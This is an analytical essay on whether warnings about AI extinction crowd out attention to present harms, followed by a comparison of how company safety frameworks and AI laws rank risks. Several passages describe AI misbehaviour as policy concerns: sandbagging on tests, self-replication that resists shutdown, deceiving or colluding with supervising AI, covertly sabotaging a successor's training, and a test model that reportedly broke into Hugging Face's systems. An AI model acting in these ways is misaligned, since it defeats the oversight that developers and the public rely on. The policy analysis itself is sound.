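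The dispute revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance above 10% within ten years, in a post with 37 million views. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says people should worry about the apocalypse, but that the subject leaves no room to discuss jobs and schools. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such warnings has mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful. Ball blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

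The critics make three claims that need different evidence:

- Talk of extinction displaces public attention to other harms.
- It displaces money, research and regulation.
- AI companies gain as a result.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, which were only about AI as a threat to humanity for one group, present harms such as bias for another, and AI's benefits for the third. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, the harm's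 likelihood within ten years, and its impact, though not every experiment used all three ratings.

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read headlines about it should rate present harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

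| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
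| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction. It just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June result is consistent with a true effect from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction remains possible. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

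These experiments can't show what happens to budgets, because a participant can rate both risks 9 out of 10 while a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both. Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas a minister or a foundation director may hear the same warnings for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether funding, expertise and regulation are drawn away from nearer harms.

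Google searches are a rough measure of attention outside an experiment. After the extinction warnings of spring 2023, searches for "AI ethics" were 1.0 standard deviation higher than they had been between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. (A standard deviation measures how much a figure normally varies.) Searches for "algorithmic bias" were 0.5 standard deviations higher and searches for copyright 1.3 higher, but searches for autonomous weapons were 0.5 lower. Several critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

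However, interest in AI of every kind was growing, so these searches might have risen even more without the warnings. Results are mixed in a statistical model that accounts for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rise by an estimated 0.3 and those for the linguist Emily Bender by 0.4, but searches for copyright fall by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. These changes could have other causes. Searches for a critic are also a poor measure of concern about bias, since people may have looked up Bender because reporters wanted her reply to the warnings.

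Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. All this evidence predates September 2026, so it can't settle whether Mollick is right about the debate now.

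### Money and laws

Grant records are a more direct test of Buolamwini's claim. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

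These are only a few grants, and foundations may have planned some of them before the statement. Marcus thinks that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. That would be far more than the $200 million, but it doesn't show that the donors would otherwise have paid for work on bias.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts US federal documents on AI by type of harm. A language model classified 684 documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills, executive orders and agency guidance. A document covers a risk "in detail" if it sets out specific measures against it.

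| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. If another fear has crowded discrimination out of federal policy, it is more likely to be fear of weapons and cyberattacks than fear of losing control of AI. But the count combines six years, so it can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after 2023. It also includes proposals that never became law.

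State legislatures have passed many more laws on nearer harms than on the safety of the most advanced AI models. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new AI laws in 2025 and singles out two, in California and New York, as safety laws for developers of such models. Illinois has since passed one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026, more than half the states had together passed over 100 new AI laws that term. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* shows that chatbots were by far the most common subject, with close to 100 bills in 34 states and at least a dozen new laws.

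Despite warnings about extinction, California's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 to stop employers from disciplining or firing people solely on the output of an automated system. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say that no other state has such a ban. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

Counting laws treats a long-fought law on advanced models as equal in importance to a narrow one on chatbots. It also can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, Richards and colleagues predicted that discussion of extinction would use up scarce legislative time, and if it did, legislators still had time to pass a great many other laws.

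International meetings support the objection better. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round-table discussions on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit. It welcomed the shift because resources were limited and, in its view, general intelligence was still remote. AI has advanced so much since then that the second reason is now weak.

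### Research

Safety research has grown much faster than research on the ethics of AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. At the main machine-learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% by 2025.

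Ethics research therefore grew, but more slowly than safety research. Concern about extinction is not clearly the reason. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Far more dealt with how models work inside (761), ways to attack them (422) or training them to behave as intended (398). Some of the researchers behind these papers probably worry about extinction, but companies also need such work to sell a reliable chatbot. The conference count may also miss some tests for catastrophic risk, because companies often publish them in their own reports.

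Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a similar change inside companies. They examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to bias. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since research on how products harm their users could hurt sales or invite lawsuits. Those incentives would give a company reason to neglect such research even if nobody feared extinction.

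### Do AI companies gain?

Marcus argues that whenever someone says AI will kill everyone, investors put in billions more. Warnings and investment have grown together, but AI's increasing abilities would have led to both. Marcus accepts that many people at AI companies sincerely believe in the danger. A company can profit from a sincere belief, so its profits are no evidence about whether the belief is true.

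Companies might also gain from regulation. Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the open release of models might help prevent a rogue AI but could also make monopolies harder to prevent. It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour whether they want regulation. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires outside audits from 2028, after opposing similar earlier efforts. That opposition doesn't fit easily with the theory that AI companies want this kind of law. The endorsement does fit, but a company that expects regulation anyway might also prefer a few similar state laws to fifty different ones.

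Companies do gain when fewer people ask about bias or energy use, whatever has drawn attention away. This is a good reason not to let companies decide alone which risks matter.

### What displacement means for a test team

Public attention to AI can grow, but a test team's time with a model often can't. Suppose that concern about extinction leads to T more hours of testing for loss of control. Let m be the share of those hours that come from work on present harms. Let s be how much an hour of the new testing helps with present harms, compared with an hour spent on them directly. Then

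change in useful hours on present harms = T × (s − m)

The table shows the effect of 100 more hours on loss of control. The figures for m and s are illustrative.

| Situation | m | s | Change for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money pays for most of the work, and some findings carry over | 0.1 | 0.3 | Gain of 20 hours |
| New money pays for most of the work, but nothing carries over | 0.1 | 0 | Loss of 10 hours |
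| A fixed team drops its bias tests | 1 | 0.3 | Loss of 70 hours |
| A fixed team drops its chemical-weapons tests instead | 0 | 0.3 | Gain of 30 hours |

Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different teams. Little work on present harms is lost when a donor who cares only about extinction pays for a new laboratory. But an outside team that has one week with a model can't spend the hours it gives to loss of control on anything else.

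Concern about extinction may well draw effort from work on other catastrophic risks. A chemist who tests for nerve agents would probably not otherwise audit hiring software. In an institute that studies weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, putting extinction first would mainly take staff time from weapons and cyberattacks. Engineers, computing power and days of early access to models are easier to reassign, so some of these could be taken from bias tests.

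Nobody seems to have measured m. The nearest evidence is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which scored 186 reports by developers from 0 (no mention of a harm) to 3 (a full account of the tests). The average score for bias fell from 1.5 for the four models released in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 for the next 11. Developers may test more than they report.

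Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias was "not a priority right now", given the political climate, and that companies often run evaluations only if they help the product or a regulation requires them. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because the costs look bad, and a third that designing new tests was extremely time-consuming. By contrast, tests for hate speech and other sensitive content were "heavily prioritized", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. If work on catastrophic risks were displacing all other work, it should have displaced these tests too.

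The interviewees' explanations were mostly political and commercial, but Reuel and colleagues did not measure how many hours companies spent on catastrophic risks. *Brainrot* (2026) observes that discrimination and hate speech have been among AI developers' main safety concerns from the start, and that cyberattacks and weapons have gained attention over the last two years. A company could keep running an old bias test after moving its best engineers to the newer subjects, and a list of its tests would not show the change.

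### Shared causes and shared remedies

A common reply to the objection is that work on extinction and work on present harms help each other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could add to existential risk from other sources. If so, reducing present harms could make extinction less likely, as it would in Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating damage.

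Some present failures also have the same cause as the feared ones. Brookings gives the example of an AI agent trained to score points in a racing game, which learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A future system that pursued the wrong goal could do far more damage, so a method that detects this fault early would help with both present and future harms. Richards and colleagues accept that some work has this double benefit, including efforts to detect manipulation by AI systems.

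How much research on extinction risk helps with nearer harms depends on the harm. Silva finds that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. A laboratory test may detect a model deceiving its operators, but it is unlikely to reveal that a hospital's software refers too few Black patients for extra care, as one widely used system did.

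A safety measure can make things worse for some people. Several papers in Silva's collection found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. For those users s is negative, so more of the same work would leave them worse off even if it took no money from anything else. A team that wants to serve both aims could favour tests that are clearly useful today, such as whether an agent hides its mistakes from the person supervising it. It could also check whether each new safeguard treats different groups of users equally well.

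### Neglected risks and neglected people

Another reply is that unprecedented risks usually get too little attention. Someone refused a loan by a biased system can complain, sue or vote, and newspapers can report the case. Extinction has no past victims to campaign for its prevention. The 38 federal documents on AI pursuing its own goals and the 28 conference papers are consistent with neglect, but such small numbers don't prove it on their own, because a very unlikely risk may deserve little attention.

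Richards and colleagues compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike. People know that an asteroid could end civilisation, but they spend little on preventing a strike because it is so unlikely. The comparison works only if extinction from AI is about as unlikely, but even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is nearly 4,000 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets.

The critics answer that many people harmed today have little say either. Silva points out that companies wrote their safety frameworks without consulting the affected communities, and that most of the frameworks require no action when a model discriminates. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race. These counts are low partly because Silva's categories place most research on social bias under ethics. But even papers on racial harm caused by safety measures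 described it as an ethical problem rather than a safety problem. Silva concludes that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who suffers it.

Silva also draws on work by Gebru and Torres that traces the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement. That history may explain whom researchers overlook, but it can't show whether AI will escape human control. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He is right, but that is no reason to neglect those issues while people are alive.

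Extinction would also kill the people Silva wants to protect, and people who have not been born have no say, so the argument about voice doesn't show that extinction should rank lower. It does expose a fault in ranking harms by expected deaths, because a wrongful arrest or a lost job usually counts as zero. Comfortable disempowerment also counted as zero until the score included a term for harm to survivors. An evaluator who adds that term because self-government matters has no good reason to leave out discrimination or surveillance. The people who suffer these harms also know more than a test team about how large the term should be.

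## How do AI companies and laws rank these risks today?

Companies and lawmakers rank AI risks indirectly, through rules about how much harm a risk must threaten before a company has to test for it, and which test results require the company to act. None of the main company policies or laws on dangerous AI states how much more a risk should count if it could end humanity's future. Companies and lawmakers publish their rules more often than their reasons, so it is often unclear whether a risk ranks high because it could end humanity's future, because it could soon kill many people, or because someone already has a test for it.

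### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company will hold back a model because of the harm it could do. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

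OpenAI sorts the capabilities that could lead to such harm into two tiers. The upper tier holds the Tracked Categories, which it tests for at every major release. A capability belongs there if its risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** There is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could plausibly reach the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
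4. **Net new.** The same people could not already cause the harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome happens, people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to avert it.

Domains A and B both meet OpenAI's severity criterion, A with 8 billion deaths and B with 10,000. The criterion requires only that the toll could reach the thousands, so A's higher toll doesn't rank it above B. The fifth criterion requires a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. Extinction qualifies because nobody can remedy it, but a gas attack also qualifies because it is instantaneous. Slow disasters can qualify if they are irremediable, but the criterion doesn't rank permanent harms above others.

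OpenAI's upper tier has three groups of capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI systems speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes known kinds of severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. For biology, Critical includes helping an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, which OpenAI thinks could kill millions. For self-improvement, it includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

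The step from High to Critical therefore depends more on novelty than on the number of deaths. Which rules apply first also depends on which abilities models develop first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the company's new models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for self-improvement. The rules about misuse therefore applied to these models before the rules about runaway research, regardless of which danger is worse.

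In a footnote, OpenAI does rank one risk above another by severity, prioritizing biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats have "higher potential severity". It uses the biological results to rate models for the combined biological and chemical category, so a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could get too low a rating. The ranking fits the argument that germs can multiply, unlike poisons, though OpenAI doesn't mention this. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "potential severity" means expected deaths or the worst case. If biological attacks are expected to kill more people than chemical ones, they rank first even with a weight of 1.

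### What OpenAI put in the lower tier

OpenAI's lower tier consists of Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five of these categories:

- Long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without a person directing them.
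- Sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests from in real use.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and gathering resources while resisting shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the AI systems that supervise it.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities.

Four of the five are abilities that an AI system would use to escape human control. They share a tier with dirty bombs, below ordinary cyberattacks and the chemical weapons in domain B. The first version of OpenAI's framework put these abilities and self-improvement in one main category. In 2025, OpenAI split that category and kept only self-improvement in the upper tier.

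| Capability | Tier in 2025 | Reason that OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Upper | The risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
| Autonomous replication | Lower | Accounts of how the harm would happen are not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological | Lower | Outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and builders face large physical barriers |
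| Persuasion | Neither | It doesn't fit the criteria for severe harm, and much of the remedy has to come from society |

The reason given for the third row applies much better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones. The scrap collectors in Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine without classified information. OpenAI calls radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk and puts research on nuclear risks first because they are likely to be much more severe. It may also doubt that a radiological attack could kill thousands, since the Goiânia accident killed four people, but the framework doesn't give that reason.

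### Must a risk be measurable?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects most strongly to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework. The old framework rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz doubts that society could deal with such a model even if people knew it was coming. He also consulted o3, one of OpenAI's own models. Its reply called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least to the lower tier.

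Mowshowitz adds that a company has to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. This is also the main objection to requiring risks to be measurable, because the worst risks are often hard to measure for the same reasons that make them so bad. Extinction has no precedent to calibrate a test against. A system capable of taking over might be able to recognise a test and hide what it can do. Tests of a single model would also miss gradual disempowerment. The risk from nerve agents is easier to measure, because a chemist can compare a model's advice with methods known to work.

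A risk that is hard to measure deserves a lower priority only to the extent that work on it achieves less. Excluding it because the test for it is crude amounts to assuming that the test has no value. Suppose that testing removes 10% of domain B's risk, which averts 80 deaths in expectation, and that AI systems that copy themselves have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction this year, or 800,000 expected deaths. A crude test for self-replication would match that benefit by removing one part in 10,000 of the extinction risk, or one part in a million with an existential weight of 100.

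But OpenAI uses its criterion to decide which risks can trigger mandatory safeguards, and there is a good argument for requiring measurability there. The criterion is reasonable for that purpose, though it is a bad way to divide up research time. If a rule might stop a release worth billions of dollars, other people need to be able to check whether its trigger has been met. Otherwise the company can always claim that its model is below the threshold, and a reassuring result from a bad test may be worse than no result. OpenAI also uses the lower tier to develop the missing tests.

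It is also unclear whether self-replication fails the criterion. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests AI models for self-replication. OpenAI's reason for saying it fails was that accounts of the danger are immature, but the same objection would apply to many routes to extinction.

By contrast, Anthropic (2026) treated difficulty in measuring a risk as a reason to do more work on it. Its policy at the time required a written case about the dangers of misaligned models once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

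Written arguments have a weakness too, because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes. The policy's priorities also depend partly on what is easy to measure. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

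### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that, as another result of the two tiers, only a high score in cybersecurity required safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI's protection against loss of control thus depended largely on how well a model could hack. A model that was poor at hacking but skilled at misleading the researchers who train its successors might not have triggered those safeguards.

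That link mattered in the summer of 2026, when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the present one.

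In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 thresholds and rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating from the company. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release but doesn't seem to replace the 2025 framework. The updated version had apparently not appeared by early December.

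OpenAI has changed some of its practice without a new framework. For Astra, it planned for criminals using the model to attack computer systems and for the model attacking them without anyone's permission. It assessed loss of control as part of the cybersecurity category. OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), whatever category of harm the model might cause. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear power stations. If the new framework adopts this rule, OpenAI will have to address a risk even if there is no reliable test for it. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it will then give extinction more weight than a disaster that kills thousands.

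### Anthropic's move towards existential threats

Anthropic has changed its definition of the harm it most wants to prevent. The first version of its policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, so Domain B's attack would qualify. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which would probably exclude a chemical attack that killed 10,000 people.

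Of the company policies and laws compared here, Anthropic's policy comes closest to putting extinction first. But it doesn't rank extinction above a destabilised world that later recovers, and it gives no number for either. Anthropic also stresses that it cares about more than catastrophic risks, and it handles others through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

Anthropic has weakened its promises about catastrophic harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of such harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for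 the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops and others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

Under a related rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the other company and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This makes more sense for weapons than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But each new model that might escape control adds another chance of catastrophe, even if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

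Anthropic now has four thresholds, and describes the harm differently for each.

| Threshold | What AI systems would be able to do | The harm that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Take the place of rare, world-leading specialists in a well-funded team | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
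| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage while people rely on them | Irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research | Do the work of large, top-level research teams, or dramatically speed it up | Threats to international security or sudden shifts in the balance of power |

COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by official counts, and humanity recovered, so the second threshold starts far below extinction. That may be sensible, since a model that can help make a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 could be close to helping with something worse. The comparison is harder to apply to chemical weapons, because it would take about 1,400 attacks like the one on Halabja to kill 7 million people. Anthropic might be thinking of economic and political consequences as well as deaths, but it doesn't elaborate.

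In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.4 no longer has thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons, only for chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's public summaries of its revisions don't mention the removal.

The new definition of catastrophic risk could explain why Anthropic dropped its threshold for radiological weapons, since even a bad attack would not threaten civilisation. But it can't explain why the company also dropped nuclear weapons, which could destabilise the whole world. Anthropic may have been influenced by the secrecy and physical barriers that OpenAI cites, or it may deal with nuclear risk somewhere else. Both explanations are guesses. Anthropic may also still be testing for a danger even if it no longer has a threshold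 for it.

### Sabotage that kills nobody

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because a harm can count without killing anyone. Suppose an AI system that a company uses to write software secretly changes how its successor learns, so that the successor hides its faults. Nobody dies that day, but if the change raises the chance of extinction over the next decade from 1% to 1.5%, it adds 40 million expected deaths, even with an existential weight of 1.

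Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. If engineers discovered the altered training, they could discard the successor and start again. An evaluator who uses this threshold therefore has to estimate both how likely the AI system is to cause the damage and how likely people are to find it.

However, "irreversibly" describes the odds of a catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself. Sabotage that permanently raised the chance of a pandemic would meet the threshold even if humanity would recover from the pandemic. Anthropic also doesn't define "global catastrophe" as extinction, so the threshold doesn't imply that existential risks get any particular weight.

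Anthropic effectively treats sabotage as an existential risk factor, because it judges an act of sabotage by what that act makes more likely. It has no such test for weapons, although a chemical attack could also raise the odds of a later catastrophe, for example by provoking a war between nuclear powers. The automated-research threshold is more like the sabotage test, because Anthropic worries that if AI systems took over AI research, every other threat on its list could develop very quickly.

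Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar to both policies. Its third version, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more tentative approach to models that might resist human control. For several kinds of misuse, Google DeepMind considers whether a model would add to expected harm on a severe scale. This test resembles a count of expected deaths and does not treat permanent harm separately.

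### A casualty threshold can't tell 100 deaths from extinction

GovAI describes these company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But the two American laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the companies do.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

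- Given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law.

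An attack that kills 100 people crosses California's threshold, and so does one that kills everyone, although the second is 80 million times as deadly. Domain B has an 8% chance in a year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and domain A has a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills everyone, so their expected deaths are equal. But a regulator who ranked domains by their chance of crossing the threshold would score B 800,000 times as high. That ranking would give each death in an extinction 1/800,000 of the weight of a death in B's attack. Raising the threshold to 5,000 deaths would not change the scores, but raising it above 10,000 would reduce B's score to zero.

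OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties has the same flaw, though it is higher. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, the casualty threshold is at least 40 times California's. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the financial threshold is about 200 times California's.

Lawmakers wrote these thresholds to determine which risks a company must assess and disclose, not to rank those risks. A company can still give extinction as much extra attention as it likes. A court can count deaths but would struggle to apply an existential weight of 1,000. A low threshold also covers smaller disasters that people can learn from. But thresholds cause problems when a company or an agency with too few staff treats every risk above them as equally urgent.

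Permanent disempowerment fits these definitions badly, because a gradual and comfortable takeover might involve no deaths, no property damage and no single incident. Under California law, an AI evading its developer's control is a catastrophic risk only if it could also contribute to casualties or damage on the required scale.

SB 53's reporting rules partly fill this gap. A developer must report when a model, outside a test, deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is also based on increased risk.

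The companies now keep separate documents for these laws. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework uses figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI (2026) still calls its older framework the foundation of its work on the most serious risks.

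The law also requires OpenAI and Anthropic to consider some dangers that they had moved down or removed from their own policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but its document for regulators has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, but California's definition includes them.

### Does the EU code count irreversibility?

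The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The code sets no minimum number of deaths for these risks. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which covers both a takeover in which nobody dies and a brief failure that engineers fix the same day.

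Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The code lists features that can help identify them, such as harm that would be hard or impossible to reverse, would spread quickly, or would set off further harms. Irreversibility is therefore one of several reasons to count a risk as systemic, but the code doesn't tell companies to rank an irreversible harm above a reversible one of the same size. Systemic risks can also include nearer harms, such as discrimination, which the two American definitions leave out.

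| Policy or law | How much harm counts | Does a takeover without deaths count? | What difference permanence makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only with economic damage on that scale | One of two ways to meet the fifth criterion |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Yes, if it is permanent | Sabotage must raise the odds of catastrophe irreversibly |
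| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Only with property damage on that scale | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Only with damage on that scale | None |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | Yes, as loss of control | Helps to identify a systemic risk |

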